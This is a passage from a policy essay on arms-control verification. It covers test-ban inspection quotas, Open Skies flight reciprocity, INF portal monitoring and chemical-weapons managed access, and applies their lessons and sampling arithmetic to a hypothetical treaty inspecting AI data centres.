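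On 15 July 1963, Khrushchev told American and British envoys in Moscow that he would permit no inspections, withdrawing his earlier offer of two or three. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, reported that there was "obviously no use arguing point", according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. The two envoys turned at once to a ban that required no inspectors.

### Who chooses the site, and who goes there

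Several less prominent disputes affected how much each inspection would be worth, including one over who could order it. Under the Western draft, an official of an international commission would certify that a tremor was unidentified and appoint a team, which the host would have to admit. Moscow spoke of inspections by invitation. When the neutral countries proposed in March 1962 that an international body of scientists should inspect on invitation, Washington thought a host could hardly refuse, but Moscow disagreed. A government that had just tested a bomb would not invite anyone to the site, so even seven inspections by invitation might be worth less than three that the host had to accept.

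The area inspectors had to search depended on how accurately seismographs could locate a tremor. Accuracy to within ten kilometres meant searching about 314 square kilometres, and accuracy to within five reduced that to 79. Foster told the Soviet side that more stations would help to narrow the search, so the Soviet Union could have exposed less land to each inspection by accepting more equipment. Dean also proposed distributing inspections according to where earthquakes occurred. About 90% of Soviet territory had few earthquakes, and most of the others occurred around Kamchatka, in the Pamir mountains, west of Mongolia and near the Turkish border. Only a few inspections would then have reached the Soviet heartland. Kuznetsov showed no interest, since he would accept only two or three stations and two or three inspections for the whole country.

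The negotiators moved closer on staffing in July 1960, when they agreed on equal numbers of Eastern and Western officials in the leading posts of the control commission. Khrushchev undid part of this in 1961 by rejecting a neutral administrator, telling the American journalist Walter Lippmann that "there are no neutral men". In August 1962 the West offered to let each country run the detection posts on its own soil with international supervisors present, but Kuznetsov rejected the supervisors too.

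The sides also disagreed about unmanned seismic stations, the "black boxes" that scientists from both countries had endorsed in September 1962. In January 1963 the United States asked for ten on Soviet territory and listed sites from northern Kamchatka to the northern Caucasus. The Soviet side offered three. It saw the stations as a check on whether each country's own network was reporting honestly, and three were enough for that. The West wanted them to locate and identify tremors, which required wider coverage. David Ormsby-Gore, the British ambassador, argued that ten would pose no security problem for the Soviet Union. In this dispute negotiators could at least have asked what the stations were for. By April Kennedy and Macmillan thought the difference fairly narrow.

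### What three or seven visits would catch

Suppose that instruments leave 100 ambiguous tremors a year on Soviet territory, the highest figure in Dean's formula, and that inspectors visit some of them at random. If one tremor was a secret test, three visits catch it 3% of the time and seven catch it 7% of the time. If *k* of the tremors were tests, the chance that *n* visits catch at least one is

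1 − C(100 − *k*, *n*) / C(100, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways of choosing *b* things from *a*. For five tests and three visits, this is 1 − (95/100 × 94/99 × 93/98), or 14%.

| Visits a year | One secret test | Five secret tests | Ten secret tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 31% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% | 90% |

A government willing to accept at most a 10% chance of missing a single test would need 90 visits. If there were five tests, it would need 37 visits to keep the chance of missing all of them to 10%. No Western negotiator asked for close to either number.

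Dean's formula of one visit for every five ambiguous tremors gives a 20% chance of catching a single test, whether there are 60 tremors or 100. Seven visits give the same chance only if the number of ambiguous tremors falls to 35. Dean cited progress in research when he cut the number of visits to eight or ten, but he gave no new count of ambiguous tremors, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall from 20 visits to seven came from better science and how much from a wish to compromise with Moscow.

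Inspectors could do better than choosing at random, because they would pick the most suspicious tremors first, such as one in a region that rarely has earthquakes. If seismologists could narrow 100 tremors down to 20 without discarding the real test, three visits would catch it 15% of the time, and seven visits 35%. But the table assumes that a team sent to the right tremor always finds proof. If it succeeded only half the time, the chance of catching a single test by choosing at random from all 100 tremors would fall from 3% to 1.5% with three visits, and from 7% to 3.5% with seven.

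As with the fare dodgers, a low chance of being caught can still deter cheating if the penalty is high enough. With three visits among 100 tremors, one test is a bad gamble only if the host would lose more than 32 times as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding (0.97 divided by 0.03). This ratio falls to 13 with seven visits and to four with 20. For a series of five tests that is useful only if all five escape notice, the ratio is about six with three visits and two with seven. The extra four visits therefore mattered most against repeated tests, which would also have been the most serious kind of cheating. How much the Soviet Union would have lost by being caught is a political judgement, on which the Senate and the Soviet leadership could reasonably have differed.

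### How to spend a few visits over many occasions

A country with seven visits also has to decide when to use them. If it uses them all by June, the other side can test freely until the new year. If it holds back too many, some tests will go unchecked that it could have inspected. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a memorandum for the American research organisation RAND, modelled this choice as a game and gave a test ban as one example.

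*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) sets out the rules in general form. The inspector has a fixed number of visits to use over a longer series of occasions. The host sees each visit and so knows how many are left. In Dresher's simplest case, the host cheats at most once, and an inspector who visits on that occasion always catches the cheating. The inspector scores +1 for catching the host, −1 if the host cheats undetected, and 0 if the host never cheats.

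Suppose an inspector has one visit and the host has two occasions to cheat. The inspector scores 1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if there is none. If the inspector always visited on the same occasion, the host could cheat safely on the other, so the best plan is to visit on the first occasion with probability one-third. A host that cheats on the first occasion is then caught a third of the time and escapes two-thirds of the time, which gives the inspector an average score of −1/3. A host that waits finds a third of the time that the visit has been used, and it can cheat safely. The rest of the time it faces certain inspection and does nothing, so the inspector's average is again −1/3. The host therefore gains nothing by choosing one occasion over the other.

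For *n* occasions and *m* visits, let S(*n*, *m*) be the sum C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*). The inspector should visit on the current occasion with probability S(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) / S(*n*, *m*), and scores −C(*n* − 1, *m*) / S(*n*, *m*) on average.

Suppose better instruments left only one ambiguous tremor a month, or 12 a year. With three visits, the inspector should check the first tremor with a probability of 22%, slightly below the 25% that an even spread would give, and can expect a score of −0.55. With seven visits, the probability is 45% and the score is −0.10. If there are 100 tremors, the scores are −0.94 with three visits, −0.86 with seven and −0.61 with 20. By this measure, three visits among 12 tremors are worth more than 20 among 100, so better seismographs could have helped the West more than winning the whole argument over the number of visits.

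Dean told Kuznetsov that two or three inspections would really be one, because the United States could never let itself run out and would argue endlessly over whether to use the rest. The game partly supports this. Its inspector holds visits back, but it doesn't save the last one indefinitely. With one visit and 11 occasions left, it uses the visit on the next occasion one time in 12, and the probability rises as fewer occasions remain.

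Von Stengel also examines an inspector who can commit in advance to such a random schedule. The host then does best to obey while any visits remain, and the inspector does better than in the original game. Cheating becomes attractive once the quota is used up, which is an argument for the multi-year quota that Kennedy and Macmillan raised. With one ambiguous tremor a month and a host that cheats at most once in seven years, the inspector's average score is −0.42 at best with four visits a year. Pooling the same 28 visits over the seven years improves it to −0.35. Pooling was also useful politically, because the West could make seven visits in a suspicious year while Moscow could say that it had conceded about four a year.

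The model leaves out a good deal, including the clues that make one tremor more suspicious than another and the chance that a team inspects the right site and finds nothing. *Inspection games in arms control*, a later survey, describes how analysts then applied such games to nuclear safeguards and to treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons.

### Whether the number mattered

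*Towards a Test Ban*, a March 1963 editorial in The Harvard Crimson, argued that the difference between seven and three inspections could not be significant for either country and that the negotiators should pick a number in between. It argued that seismology had improved and that the United States, by asking for only seven inspections, had admitted that it needed very few.

The negotiators' words give this some support. Tsarapkin called the Soviet figure a gesture of goodwill, unrelated to any count of tremors. According to the U.S. State Department's *Disto 727 from Geneva, August 16*, American officials had told Kuznetsov in August 1962 that they were not seeking to eliminate all risk, but wanted enough verification to give some confidence to Congress and the public as well as to officials. Goodby thought that the Senate, which was unenthusiastic about a full test ban, was unlikely to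 ratify one with only three inspections, and that the administration might have managed with five. He was recalling a political guess made decades earlier, which no vote tested.

But the editorial was wrong to dismiss the difference. Against a series of five tests, seven visits roughly doubled the chance of detection, from 14% to 31%. As Ormsby-Gore told the Soviet side, British scientists could not positively identify every tremor even above magnitude 4, so a government could honestly believe that visits were still necessary. Neither number of visits could offer near-certainty of catching a single small test, so wanting that certainty was not a good reason to insist on seven.

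The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, were probably a greater obstacle than the Senate. They had urged Kennedy to resume testing in 1961. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, report that Kennedy won their support for the 1963 treaty by promising vigorous underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. A full ban would have prohibited underground testing however many inspections were allowed, so seven inspections, or even 20, probably would not have satisfied them.

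The documents show the Soviet limit on the number of inspections but not the reasons for it. Khrushchev said that inspectors would spy, and compared American assurances to a cat promising to eat the mice in a room but leave the bacon. Kennedy wrote that he did not fully understand why inspections were such a problem. A few visits to remote earthquake zones would have exposed little, which suggests that Moscow objected more to giving foreigners a right of entry than to what they would see. By July 1963 Khrushchev may also have preferred a different treaty. Harriman thought that he wanted one that many countries would sign, to isolate China.

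Splitting the difference would have given five inspections, which the Senate might have accepted. But no Soviet official is on record as offering more than three, and in July the Soviet Union offered none. Every number the West proposed after 1960 was above three.

### Leaving out what could not be checked

In April 1959 the West proposed a simpler treaty that would still allow underground tests, and it repeated versions of the proposal in 1960 and 1961. In August 1962 it offered two drafts, a full ban with inspections and a limited ban covering the atmosphere, space and the sea. Moscow rejected both. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would now accept a limited ban because it avoided the question of inspections. Negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty in ten days. The United States gave up a clause permitting peaceful explosions in return for a right to withdraw if another country's tests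 threatened its security. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

The limited ban achieved what the three governments mainly wanted. The nuclear powers had carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, many of them in the open air, and the ban ended the American, British and Soviet share of that fallout. The three governments could detect violations with their own instruments. But Kimball and Boese point out that the treaty drove testing underground, where it went on for three more decades, without slowing the development of weapons. With less fallout, the public also lost its main reason to demand a full ban. Governments did not complete one until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

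These drawbacks don't show that the choice was a mistake. By 15 July 1963 a full ban with inspections was no longer available, and refusing the limited treaty would have meant more fallout without restricting underground tests. The fair comparison is with a treaty that also banned the larger underground tests. Ormsby-Gore had told the Soviet delegates in January that scientists had known since 1958 that they could detect underground explosions of about 50 kilotons. The American estimates of 1959 also included far fewer unidentified tremors above 20 kilotons than above five. A ban on underground tests above a high threshold might therefore have needed few inspections or none.

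The negotiators in Moscow left out all underground tests, including those that instruments could identify from a distance. They probably did so partly because the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep testing, and not only because inspectors could not check every test. An AI agreement limited to data centres large enough for satellites to find would leave a similar gap, and each side would have a reason to move forbidden work to smaller sites. For each exclusion, negotiators can at least ask whether an activity is left out because nobody could check it or because one of the governments wants to continue it.

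## Make access reciprocal: equal flight quotas under the Open Skies Treaty

The test-ban negotiators argued over how many visits one host could tolerate. A host may accept more visits if its rival has to accept the same number. Twenty-five countries applied this idea to aircraft in the Treaty on Open Skies, which they signed in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. Members may fly unarmed planes with cameras over one another's whole territory, and each may fly over another member as many times as that member may fly over it. The United States proposed a simpler exchange of flights in 1955, but the Soviet Union refused.

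### Why the Soviet Union refused in 1955

At a summit in Geneva, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's planes photograph their territory, so that neither could prepare a surprise attack unseen. The terms were equal, but the United States stood to learn far more because the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, was a closed society. Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues (2004), in *Open Skies*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, quote A. S. Krass's analysis of the value the photographs would have had. Krass wrote that the United States already had the weapons for a first strike on Soviet nuclear forces but lacked accurate and complete information about its targets.

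The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, objected instead that both countries were so large that anything could be hidden in them, and that the plan ignored forces stationed elsewhere. The second objection was fair, since the United States was building a network of bases abroad that Soviet planes would not have been allowed to photograph.

Dunay and colleagues find it plausible that Eisenhower expected a refusal. He also needed Soviet consent less than it seemed. Clear and Block (1999) report in *The Treaty on Open Skies*, a US Defense Department history, that he had approved the spy plane later called the U-2 the year before. It flew its first long-range mission over the Soviet Union in July 1956 and 23 more over the next four years, until Soviet forces shot one down. The United States started its first spy satellite programme in the same year. The Soviet refusal avoided making the flights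 legal but did not protect Soviet secrets, and the Soviet Union got no flights over the United States in return.

### What had changed by 1989

Satellites had made the exchange less unequal, because by the 1980s each superpower had been photographing the other's missile sites for years. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty*, a briefing for the US Congress, reports that most observers expected the flights to add little to what either side already knew.

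Soviet policy had changed too. In 1986, at a conference in Stockholm on monitoring military exercises, Soviet negotiators opposed aerial inspection until 20 days before the conference ended. Then Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, announced that his government would accept it. Outsiders learned much later that Akhromeyev had personally opposed on-site inspection, so the decision probably came from Mikhail Gorbachev and his allies rather than the army.

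President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea in May 1989, partly to test whether Gorbachev meant what he said about openness. On Canada's advice, he proposed it to all members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact.

American officials then had to decide how many flights they were willing to receive, because no treaty had ever opened the American mainland to extensive aerial surveillance. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies estimated that one Warsaw Pact flight a week, with enough notice, would not put secret programmes at unacceptable risk, so the United States could accept about 52 a year. Setting this limit before the talks began made it easier to judge the offers that followed.

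### The opening offers

NATO (1989) agreed its opening position in December. The number of flights a country had to accept would depend on its size, with at least one every three months for the smallest countries and several a month for the largest. Totals for the two alliances would roughly match, and so would those for the Soviet Union and NATO's two North American members.

Ministers met in Ottawa in February 1990. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Back Bush Idea of Unarmed Air Surveillance* (1990), an Associated Press report, NATO's formula meant two or three flights a week over the Soviet Union and only about one over the United States. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, said Open Skies would work only if all countries could make an equal number of flights over each other. Both sides could claim to be asking for parity, because NATO counted the United States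 and Canada together, with a combined territory nearly as large as the Soviet Union's, while Shevardnadze compared his country with the United States alone.

| Issue | NATO's early position | Soviet early position | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights a year over the Soviet Union | about 100 to 150 | 34 | 42, for Russia and Belarus together |
| Flights a year over the United States | about 50 | as many as over the Soviet Union | 42 |
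| Territory | all of it | some areas closed for national security | all of it |
| Whose aircraft | the observer's | the host's | the host may insist on its own |
| Finest detail in photographs | 15 cm | 30 cm | 30 cm |
| Who receives the images | the observer and its allies | every member | every member, on request |

The Soviet figure of 34 comes second-hand from Science for Peace's *Troop Cuts and Open Skies*, a Canadian bulletin article that summarised a newspaper report. The treaty's quota of 42 is much closer to that figure than to NATO's, and is within the Pentagon's estimate of one flight a week.

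The dispute over sharing images affected how useful each flight would be. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Objections Cloud Optimism for Early Accord on 'Open Skies'*, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, argued, "If information is not shared equally you cannot build confidence." Western officials told the newspaper that Moscow also wanted simpler sensors, so that NATO's better technology would give it no advantage. The American negotiator, John Hawes, objected that a country would learn from photographs of its own bases how to camouflage them better. Both arguments were reasonable, because sharing reassures the host about what the observer has seen but also shows a country that is cheating which hiding places worked.

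NATO's way of counting assumed that countries would fly only over members of the other alliance, and it soon broke down. France had predicted that some Warsaw Pact members would rather look at the Soviet Union than at Western Europe. By the second round of talks, in Budapest that April, almost everyone, including the Soviet Union's own allies, wanted to fly over the Soviet Union. The United States gave up the idea of a bargain between two blocs.

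### What each side gave up

In November 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. It covered land only as far east as the Urals, and the Soviet Union had moved about 57,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces beyond them, out of inspectors' reach. Most European governments had no satellites of their own, so observation flights over Siberia and the Soviet Far East became much more valuable to them. Soviet strategists wanted flights over the United States. The Soviet Union opened its Far East to flights in return for access to the territory of the United States and Canada.

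The Soviet delegation also asked for flights over bases in countries outside the treaty, such as the American ones in the Philippines. Bulganin had made a similar complaint in 1955. The United States refused, and some of the host governments would probably never have agreed. Moscow dropped the demand late in the talks.

Another trade removed the closed areas. The Soviet delegation had wanted to exclude parts of its territory on grounds of national security, but not even its allies supported this. The Soviet military feared that foreign aircraft would carry hidden sensors. In Irkutsk in 1990, Shevardnadze and the US secretary of state, James Baker, worked out a compromise under which the Soviet Union would open all its territory and any host could insist that observers use the host's own plane. This addressed the fear of hidden sensors, so Moscow no longer needed to close whole regions. The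 Soviet delegation formally accepted full coverage on these terms in Vienna in November 1991. Hosts can still restrict flights over hazards, such as some nuclear and chemical plants, but only under civil aviation rules on safety and the environment.

*The Treaty on Open Skies*, Thomson's briefing from the Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes the wider package NATO had put together by then. NATO offered to share data with every member, to use only sensors that everyone could buy, and to let hosts supply the aircraft. In return it asked that the cameras be good enough to be militarily useful, that all airspace be open, and that the Soviet Union pay the costs if it chose to supply the plane. A Canadian official took the package to Moscow in April 1991.

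It is uncertain how much these concessions achieved. Dunay and colleagues credit the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, after which, they write, everything changed. In Thomson's chronology, Moscow agreed to resume talks just before the coup but replied favourably on the terms only afterwards. The package gave the Soviet side something it could accept, and the coup weakened its strongest opponents. Equal terms alone had not been enough in 1990, when Soviet generals had more influence.

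### How the quotas worked

Under the *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002), each member has a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept in a year, and an active quota, the number it may make. A member's total active quota cannot exceed its total passive quota, so a country that wants to make more flights has to accept more.

Russia and Belarus shared a quota of 42 flights, the same as the United States, and a flight that crossed both countries counted once. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Turkey, Ukraine and the United Kingdom had 12 each. Portugal had the smallest quota, at two, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* (2021), which also records that the United States and Russia have since left the treaty.

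The equal-numbers rule applies to each pair of countries as well as to the totals. If the United States had the right to make eight flights over Russia, Russia had the right to make eight over the United States. No country may use more than half of its own active quota on one other country, or more than half of that country's passive quota. The United States could therefore make at most 21 flights a year over Russia and Belarus, which left at least half of their passive quota for other countries.

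Russia is much larger than the United States, so the same number of equally long flights would cover a smaller share of its territory. The negotiators therefore allowed longer flights over larger countries. A single mission could cover up to 7,200 kilometres over Russia and Belarus, compared with 4,900 over the United States.

The treaty also limits the planes' sensors. Members may use ordinary and video cameras with a resolution no finer than 30 centimetres, heat sensors no finer than 50 centimetres, and radar no finer than three metres. At 30 centimetres an analyst can tell a tank from a truck, but usually not one type of Russian tank from another. Radar works at night and through cloud, but at three metres it shows only large objects such as buildings and ships. Every sensor must be commercially available to all members, and planes may not intercept signals or transmit images during the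 flight.

A country must give 72 hours' notice before its team arrives for a flight. It must disclose the route at least 24 hours before take-off and finish the flight within 96 hours of arriving. The notice gives the host time to hide movable equipment, but not a missile silo or a large troop formation.

The host may refuse the visitors' plane and supply its own, which negotiators called the "taxi option". The United States and others insisted that a host doing this must provide every permitted sensor at the full agreed resolution, so it could not offer a plane with poor cameras. When the visitors bring their own plane, the host inspects it and sends people on the flight. Either way, the host gets a copy of the images, and any other member may buy one.

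### Equal numbers, unequal use

For the first three years after the treaty came into force in 2002, no country had to accept more than 75% of its passive quota. For Russia and Belarus, this meant 31 flights instead of 42. Nearly every member wanted some of these flights. Negotiators allotted 28 for the first year and kept the other three for Sweden and Finland, which they expected to join.

The United States also had a quota of 42, but the Congressional Research Service counted only four flights over American territory in the first year's plan. The United States planned to make nine flights, eight of them over Russia and Belarus. Few flights were planned over the United States largely because its allies did not need to fly over it and Russia wanted to spread its own limited number of flights across Europe as well.

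NATO members agreed not to fly over one another. Spitzer (2018), in *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime*, reports that in 2017 Russia made 42 flights over 28 NATO countries, including seven over the United States, while the United States made 16 over Russia and Belarus. Russia could have asked for as many flights over the United States as the United States could make over Russia, but it would have had to give up a flight elsewhere for each extra one.

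Whether the exchange of flights was equal depends on whether one compares alliances, as NATO wanted in 1990, or countries, as Moscow wanted. By 2017 the exchange between alliances was balanced, since Russia and Belarus received about 42 flights a year and Russia made 42, but Russia and Belarus together received six times as many flights as the United States did.

The flights were also worth more to some countries than to others. Poland and the Baltic states have no reconnaissance satellites and are close to Russian forces, so they had the most to learn. The United States already had better pictures, and some senators thought it should make fewer than 42 flights to save money. The Benelux countries received flights but made none, because they valued the cooperation itself. These differences can make a deal easier, because a country may accept equal numbers when it cares about something other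 than the pictures. They become a problem when one side thinks the other learns much more from each visit, as the Soviet Union did in 1955.

### Proposing inspections and then receiving them

A government that asks for strict inspections can look open at little risk if it expects its rival to refuse. If the rival accepts and asks for the same in return, the government has to consider what foreign inspectors would see in its own country.

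The United States faced this problem in the talks on intermediate-range missiles, where it had proposed inspections at any time and in any place. By 1987 Gorbachev's government was willing to accept far-reaching inspections if they also applied to American sites. American intelligence agencies, the armed forces and defence companies then had to consider Soviet inspectors arriving at short notice at sites unrelated to the banned missiles. In August 1987 the United States dropped its demand to inspect undeclared sites.

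American officials gave a different reason. Gorbachev had agreed in July to ban the missiles worldwide instead of allowing each side to keep some. Under a full ban, one sighting of a missile proves a violation because none are permitted. This argument is sound and would have justified a smaller demand even if nobody in Washington had worried about secrets. Both explanations fit the timing, and both probably contributed.

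The treaty the two governments signed allowed inspections only at listed sites. Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five. The United States could also station inspectors outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and the Soviet Union could do the same at Magna in Utah. The quotas were equal, although the Soviet Union had more than twice as many missiles to destroy. Dunay and colleagues note that Soviet inspectors could enter only a very limited number of places in the United States.

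Something similar happened on a smaller scale with Open Skies. In May 1989 Bush called for a "more intrusive and radical" version of Eisenhower's plan. By August, after officials had considered Warsaw Pact planes flying over American bases, the United States had settled on a moderately intrusive version.

Before a government proposes an AI agreement, it can ask whether it would grant the access it plans to demand. If American negotiators want to inspect any building in China at short notice, they should know whether their own government would admit Chinese inspectors to a data centre run for an American intelligence agency. If it would not, and China agrees to the demand on reciprocal terms, the American side may have to withdraw it after months of bargaining.

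### Ten visits each, or the same share of sites

Suppose, using made-up numbers, two countries agree to limit AI training and exchange lists of their data centres. Country A declares 60 and Country B declares 20. Each may make ten visits a year to the other's data centres, and its inspectors choose the sites at random.

If one site on each side is breaking the agreement, B's inspectors have a 10 in 60 chance of visiting the right one, or 17%. A's inspectors have a 10 in 20 chance, or 50%. With equal numbers of visits, B is a third as likely as A to find a violation. The two countries could instead agree to inspect the same share of sites on each side. At 30%, A would receive 18 visits and B six, and each country would have a 30% chance of finding a single violating site.

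An equal share is not always fairer, however. If a violation matters only when it involves a tenth of a country's data centres (six sites in A and two in B), the sampling formula from the test-ban example gives the results in the lower half of the table.

| Violating sites | Rule | Chance that B catches A | Chance that A catches B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each country | Ten visits each | 17% | 50% |
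| One in each country | 30% of sites (18 in A, six in B) | 30% | 30% |
| A tenth of sites (six in A, two in B) | Ten visits each | 68% | 76% |
| A tenth of sites (six in A, two in B) | 30% of sites (18 in A, six in B) | 90% | 52% |

When the number of violating sites grows with the size of the country, equal numbers of visits give nearly equal chances of detecting a violation, and equal shares favour B. The right rule therefore depends on how much cheating it takes to be dangerous. A forbidden training run needs the same number of chips in either country, however many other data centres the country has. If those chips fit in one building, the upper half of the table applies, and equal shares are the better rule.

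Country A might still object, as Shevardnadze did in 1990, that it would be receiving three times as many inspectors as its rival. One compromise, modelled on the longer flights over Russia, would give each country ten trips a year but let inspectors visit three data centres per trip in A and one per trip in B. Inspectors would then see 30 of A's 60 sites and ten of B's 20, so each side would have a 50% chance of finding a single violating site. A's government could tell its public that both countries make ten trips.

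This compromise would still expose A more than B. Inspectors would enter three times as many buildings in A, and if A's data centres also run the more advanced models, B would learn more in each one. A would then have more to lose from the same terms, as the Soviet Union did in 1955, though the reason would be A's lead in AI rather than a closed society.

As under Open Skies, both countries could use the same inspection tools, which either could buy and examine, and both could receive copies of the results. A host that feared hidden sensors could supply the equipment itself, though that may be harder to arrange for data centres than for aircraft. Members of Open Skies could check a host's camera by flying it over a target on the ground and measuring the picture. Proving that a host has not tampered with a device that reads chip records is much harder.

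### Sites that nobody declared

Inspectors who choose from a list of declared data centres cannot choose a building that is not on it. If B moves a forbidden training run to an undeclared warehouse, A could visit all 20 declared sites every year and still have no chance of finding it. Neither rule helps, because both only set how many declared sites inspectors visit.

Open Skies avoided this problem because its quotas applied to territory. Observers could choose a route over any part of the country, whether or not the host had declared anything there, which is why Europeans wanted the flights after the Soviet Union moved its tanks beyond the Urals. Similar flights might help find hidden data centres. Dunay and colleagues expected the treaty's heat sensors to be useful for watching factories day and night, and a large data centre also gives off a lot of heat. But the container of 100 chips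 that Koopmanschap and Barten describe would probably look like any other small industrial building.

Finding a hidden site on the ground requires challenge inspections. Suppose A has used satellites and other intelligence to identify 50 suspicious buildings in B, one of which might hold the hidden chips. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that B has 60 declared sites instead of 20, and that A can make 20 visits a year, divided between declared sites and suspicious buildings.

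If A uses all 20 visits on declared sites, it has a 33% chance of finding a violation there and no chance of finding one in a hidden building, so B would cheat in a hidden building. If A uses 11 visits on declared sites and nine on suspicious buildings, it has about an 18% chance of finding a violation in either place. The second plan is much better because B would take whichever route was safer, even though A is less likely to find a violation at a declared site.

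The arithmetic leaves out a drawback of this plan. A would choose nine buildings that B never offered to show, and under reciprocal terms B could do the same in A. The United States declined this kind of exchange in 1987.

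## Limit what each inspection reveals

A host that refuses inspectors may be protecting a secret unrelated to any violation. If inspectors can check compliance without seeing that secret, the host can accept more visits without concessions in return. Negotiators have tried letting hosts cover secret items, keeping inspectors outside the factory gate, and building instruments that give only a yes-or-no result.

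### Letting the host cover things up

A host cannot refuse a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, but it keeps some control over what the inspectors see. Under this arrangement, called managed access, the host may cover equipment or limit the inspectors' movements as long as it addresses the compliance concern in another way.

The convention's organisation, the OPCW, carries out the inspection with a team that includes no nationals of the accusing or accused state, though the accuser may send an observer. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the timetable for an undeclared site.

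| Deadline, in hours after the team enters the country | What the host must have done |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before entry | received the name of the site |
| 12 | started recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 | accepted the boundary the accuser asked for, or proposed another |
| 36 | brought the team to the boundary |
| 108 | let the team inside |

If the two sides still disagree about the boundary 72 hours after the team reaches it, the host's boundary applies, but it must enclose the whole area that the accuser named. The host therefore has up to five days between learning where the inspectors want to go and letting them in. During the wait, the team watches the exits, checks departing vehicles, and samples air, soil and waste water just outside the boundary, but it may not search people or their private cars. Once inside, the team may stay for 84 hours unless the host agrees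 to more.

The host may put away papers, switch off computers, drape equipment and limit chemical analysis to whether banned substances are present. It may also ask the team to choose a certain number of buildings at random rather than enter all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has kept from view is unrelated to the accusation, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

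Inspectors could treat a data centre in a similar way. Suppose a host covers 200 racks in a building that it says is used for ordinary commercial computing, and lets the team choose 20 to uncover. The other 180 would stay hidden. If a tenth of the 200 racks held undeclared AI chips, the team would have an 89% chance of finding at least one of those racks. If only two racks held such chips, the chance would fall to 19%.

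The five-day wait would be a bigger problem for computing than for chemicals. Nerve agents can leave traces in soil and drains, and a host would struggle to move thousands of chips past inspectors at the exits. But an operator can take just minutes to delete records of what the chips have computed. A visit on this timetable could establish that a building holds AI chips, but probably not what they did last month.

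No member has tested these rules against an unwilling host. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that nobody had requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years. Members have asked for other missions instead, including to Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. In March 2026, five European states chose a milder procedure from the same article, a request for clarification, and Russia replied eight days later, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

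The OPCW trains its inspectors for challenge inspections, but by May 2025, 51 of its 193 members had not said where an inspection team should enter the country, and 107 had provided no information on the radio frequencies the team could use. A timetable measured in hours depends on governments settling such details in advance.

### Watching the factory gate

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors monitor factories at Votkinsk and Magna from outside the gates, without entering the plants. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, up to 30 inspectors could watch the exits at each site day and night for up to 13 years. They could also patrol the perimeter.

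The Americans at Votkinsk had a difficult task because the factory still assembled a permitted missile, the SS-25, that resembled the banned SS-20. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters on similar railway wagons. The main difference was in the second stage, which was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. The inspectors needed to detect this 20-centimetre difference to tell the missiles apart, but they did not need to know how the SS-25 worked.

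The negotiators kept the most revealing checks for the fewest objects. Inspectors measured and weighed vehicles large enough to hold a banned missile. An X-ray machine called CargoScan then measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage inside the wagon. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also choose a missile and look into its canister with the cap open. If the plant had shipped 80 missiles in a year and one had been a banned SS-20, those eight checks would have had only a 10% chance of finding it, but a cheat would also have had to get it past CargoScan.

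The United States did not assemble any missile that resembled a banned one, so the Soviet Union had no equivalent American plant to watch. For the sake of reciprocity, the Americans opened Magna, a former rocket-motor plant. The treaty also tied the access to the reason for it, so each side would lose the right to watch the other's gate if, after the first two years, the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling lookalike missiles.

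Even this narrow measurement caused trouble. The treaty entered into force in June 1988, but the two governments did not finish agreeing on procedures until December 1989. The Federation of American Scientists describes a serious dispute at Votkinsk over installing and first using CargoScan. American and Soviet officials settled it with technical and operational changes that met Soviet concerns without weakening the machine. CargoScan went into operation by the end of March 1990, 22 months after the treaty took effect, even though Washington considered it critical, it measured only the size of an object, and both sides wanted the treaty to work.

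### Answering only yes or no

Verifying a treaty to dismantle nuclear warheads would be harder than checking a missile's length. Inspectors would have to confirm that the object in a sealed container was a real warhead and not a dummy. They could do this by measuring its radiation, but a detailed reading would also reveal facts about the design. Scientists have therefore developed information barriers, devices that take the full measurement inside a sealed box and show the inspectors only a green or a red light.

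The device can check for agreed attributes, such as whether the object contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade and whether there is more than a certain amount. Or it can compare the object with a template, the stored radiation pattern of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A cheat could pass an attribute test by putting enough weapons-grade plutonium in a dummy. A template test is harder to fool, but the inspectors must first be sure the reference warhead is real.

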